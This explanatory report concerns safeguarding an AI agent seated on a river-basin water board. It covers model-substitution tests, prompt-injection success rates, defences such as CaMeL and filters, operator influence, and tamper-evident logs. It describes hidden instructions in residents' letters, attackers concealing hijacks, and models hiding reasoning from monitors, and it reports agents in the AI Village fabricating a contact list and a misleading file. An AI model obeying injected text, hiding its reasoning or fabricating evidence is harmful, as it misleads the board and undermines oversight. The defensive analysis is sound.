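Dividing 0.06 by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 2.5. If both models were equally likely to match the earlier decisions, a gap at least this large would appear about 1% of the time. The board therefore has good evidence that the new model decides some cases differently. The true gap is plausibly between about 1 and 11 percentage points.

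The result doesn't show that the change is bad, because the test measures agreement with the old model and so counts corrected mistakes against the new one. The water authority could ask independent hydrologists to judge the 18 mismatches without telling them which model made each decision. If they prefer the new decision in 12 cases, the old one in four and neither in two, the change looks like an improvement. If most of the mismatches are unjustified refusals to small farms, the board should reject the new model despite its 91% agreement with the old one.

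A small gap can also mislead, because a test of this size would detect a true fall in the matching rate from 97% to 94% only about three times in ten. The board should therefore decide beforehand how large a fall it will tolerate and use enough cases to rule out a larger one. It could also run both models on the same cases. This usually makes differences easier to detect, but it requires a different formula because the two results are no longer independent.

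The sample should include difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that one reseller appeared to run in its place. Their scores were close on a set of science questions (44.61% and 42.93%) but far apart on competition mathematics (14.44% and 3.33%). A sample of two hundred routine licence renewals might similarly miss a weakness that would appear only in a severe drought.

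### Three rules for succession

The board's rules suspend the appointment when the contractor installs a new model or changes the agent's aim. They don't yet specify what the board must do before the appointment can resume, or which smaller changes can go ahead without a vote. Three more rules would cover these cases.

| Rule | Changes that trigger it | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
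| Automatic succession | New machines or software repairs, with the same weights, settings, instructions and tools | The secretary records the change and repeats the identity checks | Small changes add up unnoticed |
| Renewed approval after testing | New weights from the same developer, compression, new settings, tools that only read data, or reworded instructions with the same aim | The seat pauses until the agent passes an acceptance test and the board confirms it | The test omits the case that later goes wrong |
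| New appointment | A different aim, operator or principal, a model from another developer, or tools that give the agent new powers | The old term ends and the agent competes with other candidates | The seat may stay empty for months |

If the board applied automatic succession to everything, the supplier would in effect choose the member each time it released a new version. Requiring a new appointment for every version would give the board the most control, but the board would spend much of its time appointing advisers. It might also keep an outdated model just to avoid the procedure. Renewed approval suits most new versions of an advisory agent. A voting seat needs a stricter rule, because the members appointed one particular decision-maker to share their power. Any change to the weights of a voting agent should require a new appointment.

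Tests should compare each new version with the one the board originally appointed as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose each of ten successive updates changes the outcome in 3% of the cases where the model still agrees with the original, and never changes one back. Each update would look minor, but after the tenth, the model would agree with the original in only about 74% of cases (0.97¹⁰). The secretary should therefore keep the original test cases and decisions, and the board should consider a new appointment once the total change exceeds a limit it has set.

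If a repeat test still indicates an undeclared change, the secretary should suspend the seat while the contractor explains what happened. An honest fault might need only a repair and renewed approval. If the contractor knowingly substituted a cheaper model, the board should end the appointment, even if the substitute gave good advice, because it can no longer trust the contractor's declarations.

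For a planned retirement, the contractor should name a successor early enough for both models to prepare papers on the same questions for at least two meetings. The board would act only on the old model's papers during that time. Once confirmed by the board, the successor takes over the seat's records and promises, and the secretary issues it a new credential. If the board has not confirmed a successor before the old model becomes unavailable, any delegated powers lapse, the seat stays vacant, and the water authority's hydrologist has to deliver any fish counts still due.

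## Protecting what the system receives and sends

Even after the board has confirmed which model, instructions and memory the agent in the ninth seat uses, an outsider can change the agent's advice by changing what it reads. Suppose the board gives the seat a trial vote on motion 14, which would cut the August release to irrigators by 10%. The water authority's hydrologist has written a paper in favour. The paper has to get from her laptop to the agent, and the agent's vote has to get to the secretary, who counts the votes.

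### From the hydrologist to the count

| Stage | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The hydrologist sends her paper to the secretary | Impersonation: a stranger writes from a similar address. Alteration: somebody changes 10% to 1% | Her digital signature on the whole file |
| The secretary sends the meeting file to the agent | Disclosure: an outsider reads the confidential annex on illegal pumping. Replay: somebody resends last year's paper, which still has a valid signature | Encryption, dates and single-use numbers |
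| The contractor's software passes the file to the model | Operator interference: the contractor leaves out a paper or adds an instruction | Control and inspection by others |
| The model reads the file | Prompt injection: a landowner's letter contains instructions to the agent | Defences around the model, since a secure channel doesn't help |
| The agent sends its vote to the secretary | Forgery, alteration or replay of a vote | A signature that covers the motion as well as the vote |

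Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. When the secretary's computer connects to the contractor's server, the two machines agree on a temporary secret key and use it to encrypt everything they exchange. The server also presents a certificate, which lets the secretary's computer check that it has reached the contractor. TLS, the usual standard for web connections, works this way and also detects changes to messages in transit.

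This protection ends with each connection. The hydrologist's paper passes through a mail server, the secretary's files and the contractor's server, and each of them decrypts it. An administrator at any of these points could change a figure before the next connection begins. Her signature stays with the file, so the agent's software can detect a change made at any point. The board needs signatures as well as encryption, because a stranger can send a forgery over an encrypted connection. Encryption also doesn't hide when somebody sent a message or roughly how long it was. If the agent writes long papers only when it objects, an observer could guess its position from the size of the file.

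Signed votes need the same protection against replay as other signed requests. If the agent signed only the word "for", anyone who copied that message could send it again at the next vote. The signed vote should include the motion's number, a hash of its exact wording, a time limit and a number that the secretary's system accepts only once. The hash stops anyone from attaching a vote for a 10% cut to a motion amended to a 20% cut.

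An attacker could also stop the agent's vote from reaching the secretary. The secretary should return a signed receipt that repeats the vote, and the agent's software should alert the water authority if no receipt arrives before the count closes.

### How MCP and A2A carry messages

The agent also needs a common format for communicating with tools and other agents. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), for messages between agents.

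With MCP, the gauge database provides the agent with a list of tools and a written description of what each one does and what information it needs. The contractor's software passes these descriptions to the model. When the model's output calls for the reading from gauge three on 1 June, the software sends the database a structured request and adds the reply to the model's input.

With A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its address, its skills and how callers must authenticate themselves. To get a flow forecast, the irrigators' agent reads the ninth seat's card, authenticates itself and sends a message. The ninth seat's agent opens a task, reports its progress and returns the forecast. Neither agent has to show the other its instructions, memory or tools.

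Both protocols can run over encrypted connections and use the login standards described earlier. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it, what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The water authority and its contractor also have to decide which tools to connect, which actions need a person's approval and whether to believe the results the tools return. They even need to check each tool's description, because the model reads it and a dishonest supplier could put instructions in it.

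What the board can require of another agent depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The river-basin board deals with all three. The contractor controls the ninth seat's sub-agents, and the board can require member organisations' agents to sign their messages. But the board can't set rules for the software that residents use to write letters, so it has to protect the agent at the point where the agent reads those letters.

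### Why hostile instructions survive a secure channel

The landowner's objection described earlier, with its hidden instruction to any AI system, would pass every check on the channel, because the landowner did send that text. Encryption may even help the attacker, because a filter between the sender and the agent can't scan encrypted text.

The instruction can work because a language model receives the board's question, the contractor's instructions, the hydrologist's paper and the landowner's letter as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark where each document begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This makes the model less likely to obey the letter, but nothing in the model makes obedience impossible. By contrast, the database that stores the letter will never act on its contents, because it treats them only as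 data.

Banning instructions from letters wouldn't work either. "The board should reject motion 14" is a legitimate request to the members, and an AI member has to understand it to consider the landowner's case. The difficulty is getting the model to treat the sentence as the landowner's request and not as an order.

### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure the danger by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025 or earlier. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least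 once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of attempts, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The participants knew the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers often don't know. But a public board reveals more than most targets do. The landowner knows the motion, the date, the supporting papers and that the agent has to vote for or against.

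For its Claude Opus 5 system card, a report on tests of that model, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's work to estimate how often an attacker would succeed within a given number of attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

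Tests that use stored attacks understate the danger from an attacker who can revise an attempt after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) started with existing attacks on 1,024 web tasks and then allowed up to 64 attempts on each. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents usually tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so that it couldn't resist just by recognising something dangerous. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outer defences.

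| Test | Model attacked | Success with fewer attempts | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% with 1 | 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% with 1 | 20.0% within 15 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% with 1 | 30.66% within 64 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% with 1 | 65.23% within 64 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% within 150 | 34% within 320 |
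| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 95% within 150 | 99% within 320 |

These rows show that a success rate means little without the number of attempts. We can't use them to rank the models, because the tasks and attackers differ. GPT-5.5 resisted the original attacks better than Sonnet 5 but did much worse once the attacker could adapt.

An attack's success also depends on which model the attacker uses. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attackers running on older Gemini Flash models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while attackers running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An agent that passes its test may therefore become easier to attack as attackers get newer models, even if nobody has changed the agent.

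A contractor that switches to a cheaper model may also make the seat more vulnerable to hidden commands. In Anthropic's test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust version of GPT-5.6, succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than larger Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

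Most of these tests use a bare model or an experimental agent. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest against complete commercial agents, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the most realistic so far. Its results should be more relevant to the kind of product a public body would buy.

### Attacks on advice and on votes

How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of harm. *BrowseSafe++* separated attacks that only changed the agent's answer from attacks that made it change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded on 40.57% of tasks and the second on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. This is a problem for advisory seats, whose only output is an answer. An agent that would refuse to follow instructions in a letter to open a dam gate might still change its recommendation because of the same letter.

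A vote has very few possible values, which makes it a convenient target. *JevBreak* (2026) tested attacks on seven systems that sort records into categories. The attacker chose a wrong category and revised the input, guided by the probabilities that the system returned with each answer. This forced the chosen error on 31.6% to 99.4% of the records that each system had first classified correctly. A successful attack typically took between 17 and 72 tries and cost about two cents at most.

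The contractor can make this harder by never showing outsiders how close a vote was and never letting them question the ninth seat's agent privately. Limiting the number of questions helps less than it seems to, because sixty requests spread over a day can look like ordinary use. An attacker can also practise on another copy of the same model, or on a different model. When Dziemian and colleagues reused 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models they tested.

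### The risk over many documents

Small risks add up when an agent reads many hostile documents. If each has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 200 here are hostile documents only. If the board receives 200 letters and two are hostile, the chance is about 1%.

Attempts are independent if we learn nothing about the next one from the failure of the last. Attempts that share an author, a method or a target are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the agent has a weakness on one subject in ten, where each hostile letter has a 5% chance of succeeding, and no weakness on the other nine. The average chance per letter is still 0.5%. But if 200 hostile letters all concern one randomly chosen subject, at least one will almost certainly succeed if the agent is weak there, and all will fail if it isn't,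 so the overall chance of a success is about 10%.

The chance that at least one of the 200 attempts succeeds would be 0.5% if they all succeeded or failed together, but 100% if no two could succeed together, because the separate 0.5% chances would add up. The same average rate can therefore mean a cumulative risk anywhere from 0.5% to 100%, so the board needs to know how the successes are distributed.

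The published results show that the outcomes of repeated attacks are strongly dependent. Anthropic's coding tests gave attackers 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with its "thinking" mode on, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, attackers would have broken about 27 scenarios, but they broke 13. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer's screen, the rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published in The Decoder, reports an older test in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100, where independence would give about 99%.

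Dependence lowers the chance of at least one success but concentrates the failures. The board might pass tests on 13 subjects and still have a serious weakness on the fourteenth, perhaps water rights. If twenty water boards use the same model, a letter that succeeds against one might work on many others in the same week. An attacker who learns from each failure also makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, so a rate measured with stored attacks can't simply go into the formula.

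### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist hostile instructions. OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trained it against models that were learning to defend themselves. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't seen in training. GPT-Red also took control of a real vending machine's AI manager, cut the price of one item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

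OpenAI has used these attacks in training since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI, testing its own product, found no loss of ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. But in Anthropic's test, which used a different kind of attack, the same model failed within 15 attempts 20% of the time. So training against one attacker may not protect a model against others.

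*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A supplier that advertises a million training examples should be able to explain how much they differ.

Some filters check incoming material before the model acts on it, and others check the model's action before it takes effect. Anthropic uses both kinds. In the coding tests, a filter on incoming material reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. In the browser tests, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They broke 11 without extra safeguards and none with both filters in place.

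The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this last result alongside OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still show no failures about one time in twenty. Filters can also fail badly against people who study them. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that tested twelve published defences, several of which had seemed almost perfect. When the study let attackers adapt, their success rates rose to over 90%.

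A filter that is too strict would also hurt the board. Letters from the public are full of commands like "You must stop this cut", and if the filter blocked those letters, the board would not hear from the angriest residents. The secretary should see every blocked letter and be able to restore it, and the contractor should report how many harmless letters the filter blocked.

### Separating orders from evidence

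A more reliable approach is to keep documents away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's spotlighting technique, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and its FIDES system, which controls where information may flow. Marking takes little effort but still relies on the model to treat marked text as untrusted, whereas information-flow control relies on a separate program with fixed rules, like the one that guards the gates.

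CaMeL, another design of this type, would work for the ninth seat roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the secretary's question. It writes a fixed plan: fetch the gauge readings, summarise the letters, draft a paper and send it to the secretary.
2. A second model reads the letters. It has no tools and can only return text or figures.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and labels everything that came from a letter as untrusted.
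4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. It might allow untrusted text in the draft, for example, but never let it choose a recipient or change a gate setting.

Nothing written in the landowner's letter can add a step to this plan. In the designers' own tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, an agent protected this way completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% without protection. The lost tasks are often those where the next step depends on what a document contains. If a letter mentions a broken gauge, for example, the agent can't go and inspect it unless the plan already allows for that.

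The guarantee also covers only the system's actions, not the opinions it forms. A hostile letter could still distort its own summary, which could then influence the paper or the vote. The contractor can reduce this risk by letting the second model answer only a fixed set of questions, such as whether the writer supports the motion, which gauge they mention and what figure they claim. These answers leave out some of what people wrote, so the board's human members should read the letters themselves.

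### Limits and a second route

Limited permissions reduce what someone can achieve by deceiving an agent, though they don't make the agent harder to deceive. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" against such threats, and says that stopping confused deputy attacks takes several controls together, including the minimal permissions and fixed rules described earlier. These controls suit an agent that moves gates, but they do much less for a voting agent because its power can't be reduced below one vote.

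Confirmation by another route is more useful for votes. The secretary could ask the contractor to run the agent twice, once with the full file and once without the letters from the public. If the vote changes, a person reads the letters to find out why. The letters may contain good evidence, so a changed vote doesn't prove an attack. The secretary can also check any figure that decided the vote against the gauge itself, or ring the hydrologist on a number already on file.

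The person who confirms must see the action itself, such as the recorded vote or the command to the gate. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because attackers in the Gray Swan contest often kept any trace of the hijacking out of the final reply. Twenty minutes of staff time is a small burden for one vote a month, but the same check on every gate movement would remove most of the benefit of delegating them.

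### When the operator is the one giving hidden instructions

Every defence so far depends on the operator acting in the board's interest. The contractor writes the agent's instructions, and developers train models to follow them. If the contractor adds "When the evidence is close, prefer the smaller cut", it can sway the agent's vote without breaking into anything. The vote still arrives on time with a valid signature, and filters would not block the added instruction because it came from the trusted source.

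The contractor could influence the vote without writing an instruction. It could leave the hydrologist's annex out of the file, put the irrigators' evidence first, or rerun the agent until it votes the way the contractor wants.

A model that is better at resisting outsiders may not be better at resisting its operator. Opus 5.5 did well against prompt injection, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's coding and computer-use comparison, which was run without the company's production safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to harmful operator instructions than Sonnet 4.6. Persistence can also make a model more likely to give in, and an operator can continue a conversation for as many rounds as it likes. VentureBeat describes an independent test in which attempts to talk GPT-5.2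 out of its safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several rounds.

Developers have begun to restrict operators in small ways. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which is meant to stop API customers from editing what the model has already seen and written. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and Anthropic presents it as protection against copying the model. It could also make an agent's earlier reasoning harder to falsify, but the operator still writes the initial instructions.

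**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy. If the contractor publishes the agent's full instructions, irrigators and environmental groups can both check them for bias. Attackers can read them too, which is a real drawback, but participants in the Gray Swan contest already knew a great deal about their targets, and a defence that works only while its wording is secret probably won't last long. The contractor can still keep passwords and the exact settings of its filters private. Disclosure fails if the published text isn't the text in use, so it needs attestation to show that the two match. It also fails if a harmless-looking sentence has an effect that nobody notices.

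**Shared control** means that the contractor can't change the instructions alone. The signing device could accept votes only from an agent whose instructions both the contractor and the secretary have approved. For a contested seat, the board could name one representative of the farms and one of the environmental groups and require both to approve any change. Each side would then have a reason to read the wording carefully, but could also block a change it disliked, including an urgent repair. The water authority should therefore be able to suspend the agent immediately, but not rewrite its instructions.

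**Outside inspection** can find bias that isn't visible in the text. An auditor could write 100 pairs of invented cases that differ only in whether a farm or a town would benefit. Suppose the agent treats both sides alike in 58 pairs, favours the farm in 30 and favours the town in 12. If it had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The auditor would have good reason to look for the cause in the instructions, the file or the model itself.

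Inspection can miss an instruction that applies only to one landowner's name, because the agent would pass all 100 tests unless the auditor happened to use that name. A contractor that recognised the tests could also remove the instruction for the day. The auditor should therefore get the exact input from a real meeting through the secretary and rerun it on a separate copy of the agent. Testing the model before its release doesn't replace this check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and another outside evaluator tested the model before its release. Those evaluators could not examine instructions that a water board's contractor would write months later.

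Disclosure and occasional inspection are probably enough for an advisory seat, because eight people still have to find the advice convincing. A voting seat also needs shared control. If the contractor refuses to share control, perhaps because the instructions are a trade secret, the board should keep the seat advisory, because it would otherwise be giving a vote to a company whose reasons it isn't allowed to read.

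## Recording participation and correcting errors

Shared control and inspection won't stop every attack on the ninth seat's vote. When an attack succeeds, the board may have to work out what happened at a meeting months earlier, after the instance that voted is gone. It can only do this from records made at the time.

### The record of one vote

Suppose the trial continues through the summer, and the agent votes against motion 14, the 10% cut to the August release. To reconstruct that vote, an investigator would need these entries:

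| Item | Entry for motion 14 | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Register number, and a number for the instance that voted | Signing device |
| Model | Version, settings and a hash of the weights | Attesting chip |
| Principal | The water authority, and the grant of power behind the vote | Secretary |
| Instructions | Full text and its hash | Contractor and secretary |
| Documents | A hash of each file, and whether the software loaded all of it | Secretary for files sent, contractor for files loaded |
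| Tools | Each request in full, and the reply | Contractor and the gauge database |
| Sub-agents | Who started each one, its task, its limits and its answer | Contractor |
| Output | The vote and the paper, including any runs that the contractor didn't file | Contractor and secretary |
| Time | When each step began and ended | Contractor and secretary |
| Human approvals | Who approved which exact text, and when | Secretary's login server |

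The third column matters as much as the second, because whoever is responsible for an entry could falsify it or leave it out. When two parties see the same event, both should record it so that an investigator can compare their accounts.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder with similar fields for agents that use tools. It records the action the model proposed separately from the action the software carried out. If the ninth seat's model produced "for" and the contractor's software sent "against", the two entries would show where the change happened. Fixed fields also make a long record easier to search. In a test on artificial data, a structured search for delegated tasks returned only relevant entries, while fewer than 8% of the results from a plain text search were relevant.

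The approval entry may not prove that the named member gave approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm which claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server that issues permissions had no approval on file. The confirmation was evidence only of a click in software that the agent's own operator ran. The board should therefore collect approvals through the secretary's server, with the exact wording attached.

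Even a genuine approval can't show that the person understood what they approved. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes having a person approve a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, instead of constantly asking them for approval.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A board would need to list those records itself, even if the Act covered its agent.

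### What the agent did and why it did it

These entries can establish that the agent read a landowner's letter and then voted against the cut, but not that the letter caused the vote. Members could ask the agent for its reasons, but its answer would be more generated text. As *Hearsay* (2026) notes of its own records, an accurate log of an agent's words is evidence that the agent produced them, not that they are true.

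Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reid and colleagues regard it as well established that this text can be unfaithful, meaning that it suggests one plan while the model acts on another. They still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decision, because the model uses the text to work through the problem and can't succeed at some tasks unless certain content appears there. Training could make the text less useful for this purpose. If developers train models to satisfy a monitor that reads their reasoning, the models may learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Training for efficiency could also make the reasoning harder for people to read.

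Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their recorder. Chains of thought vary in form between models and versions, they may contain private information or trade secrets, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log them. Where the contract allows, the board could keep them to give an investigator leads, but it shouldn't accept them as proof of a motive.

Reasons the agent gives after the vote are even weaker evidence, because they can sound convincing and show no sign of an attack. An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it. Suppose the agent says it opposed the cut because gauge three showed a high flow. The auditor runs the agent 20 times on the original file and 20 times with a low reading at gauge three. If it votes against the cut 18 times in the first set and 17 in the second, the gauge probably didn't decide the vote, unless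 other evidence would have been enough without it. If the votes against fall to four when the auditor removes the landowner's letter, the letter had a large effect. The test measures what usually influences the agent, so it can't prove what influenced the original vote.

### Hash chains

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the record since June. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using hashes, short strings that change whenever the original data does. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

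A toy version uses whole numbers. The rule is to multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log records a 10% cut, 4 gauge readings and 9 documents. Starting from zero, the hashes are:

- 7 × 0 + 10 = 10
- 7 × 10 + 4 = 74
- 7 × 74 + 9 = 527, which leaves 27

If somebody later changes the 10% to 1%, the hashes become 1, 11 and 86. A secretary who wrote down 27 in June will notice that the last hash has changed, even without a copy of the log. Somebody could easily find another set of entries that also ends in 27, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

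The chain doesn't protect the log from the contractor, who controls all of it and could change the first entry and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of this kind and notes that only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. At the end of each meeting, the contractor should therefore give the latest hash to the secretary, a representative of the farms and one of the environmental groups. The hash doesn't reveal what the log contains, but if the contractor later rewrites the log, it will no longer match the hash they all hold.

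### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the latest one. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The software hashes each entry.
2. It hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash, the root, which the secretary keeps.

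To prove that C is in the log, the contractor supplies C, the hash of D, and AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the answer with the secretary's root. The proof needs two hashes and doesn't reveal the contents of A, B or D.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A balanced tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof contains 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

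*Right to History* (2026) points out that public logs of this type already protect the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. These logs support consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of a log has only added entries to an older one. If the farms and the environmental groups held different roots for the same log, such a proof would fail, and they would know that the contractor had shown them different histories.

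Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain with Merkle trees and put the roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history. It added about 48 microseconds to each event, and putting the roots of 100,000 events on the blockchain cost $2.30. They think a public blockchain is justified mainly when the parties haven't agreed on anyone neutral to hold the roots. The river-basin board can have its secretary and the rival groups' representatives hold them instead.

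### Events that nobody logged

Suppose an employee of the contractor privately asks the agent how best to defeat motion 14, and the software doesn't log the conversation. Every hash and signature in the log will still be correct, because there is no entry to alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all.

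Zhao proves that no cryptography applied to an agent's own log can reveal actions that the operator left out. The agent may have done only what the log contains, or it may also have done something forbidden that the operator omitted. The log is identical in both cases, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, and a clean verdict would be wrong in the second case.

The board therefore needs a second record from somebody else. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The log is missing a message sent from that account, but a person using the same account might have sent it instead of the agent.

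*Hearsay* puts the second record between the agent's software and the model, where a separate program logs every request and reply. An auditor then compares the two records. An entry found only in the outside record was omitted from the agent's log, and an entry found only in the agent's log was fabricated or rewritten. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparing it with the outside record caught all 28.

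This method depends on an honest party running the outside record, so the water authority, not the contractor, should run it. It also assumes that the agent's software has no other route to the model. If the employee asked a separate copy of the model for advice, neither record would contain the conversation.

Zhao also recommends deciding what an investigation will test before anyone reads the records. The board could test whether the ninth seat cast every vote in June and July on instructions that both the contractor and the secretary had approved, whereas nobody can check a claim that "the AI seat behaved properly". One vote on unapproved instructions would disprove the claim about approval. To support it, the auditor would need independent evidence about every vote. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record. Losing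 a record is itself a failure, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

### When several agents contribute

Reid and colleagues distinguish which agent caused an outcome from who authorised that agent to act, though investigators often have to answer both questions together. To answer the first, they recommend an execution-chain log of each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results in order, with the context needed to follow them. They also recommend an identifier for each running instance.

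A complete log can still leave the blame unclear when several agents contribute to an error. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. All four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

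Sometimes harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, and no single one was decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and think that only the whole group of agents can then count as the cause. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which gives an idea of how large such a group can be. Reid and colleagues advise deciding beforehand which person or organisation answers for each role, as the board has done by making the water authority responsible for its seat.

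Records are also hard to match when messages pass between organisations. Suppose the power company's agent sends a forecast to the irrigators' agent, which passes it to the ninth seat's agent with one figure changed. Each organisation logs its own part, but if the three logs identify the message by different numbers, nobody can match their entries. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a shared tamper-evident log, in which each organisation signs the entries about its own agents. A signature doesn't prove that an entry is true, but it stops the organisation from later denying that it made the entry. The board can require this of its member organisations, but not of every resident who writes a letter.

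### Full records and confidential deliberation

The full record of one vote might include the annex on illegal pumping, residents' letters and the questions members asked the agent while deciding how to vote. If members expect their questions to be published, they may stop asking awkward ones, or ask a private chatbot instead and leave the board with no record. The board has three main ways to keep the evidence without publishing all of it.

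| Method | Who can read the record | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Nobody, until a dispute | Protects candid discussion | A problem that nobody suspects stays hidden |
| Limited access | Named inspectors | Inspectors can find problems before anyone complains | They can leak, or favour whoever chose them |
| Public summary | Everyone | Residents can understand it quickly | Its author decides what to leave out |

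An auditor can open part of a sealed log without exposing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But the software derives these keys from a single batch key, and a court that obtained it could open every entry in the batch.

The software also needs to add a random number to a short entry before hashing it. Otherwise, if the entry contained only "for" or "against", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

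The agent shouldn't write the public summary alone. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarized meetings between several parties and leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

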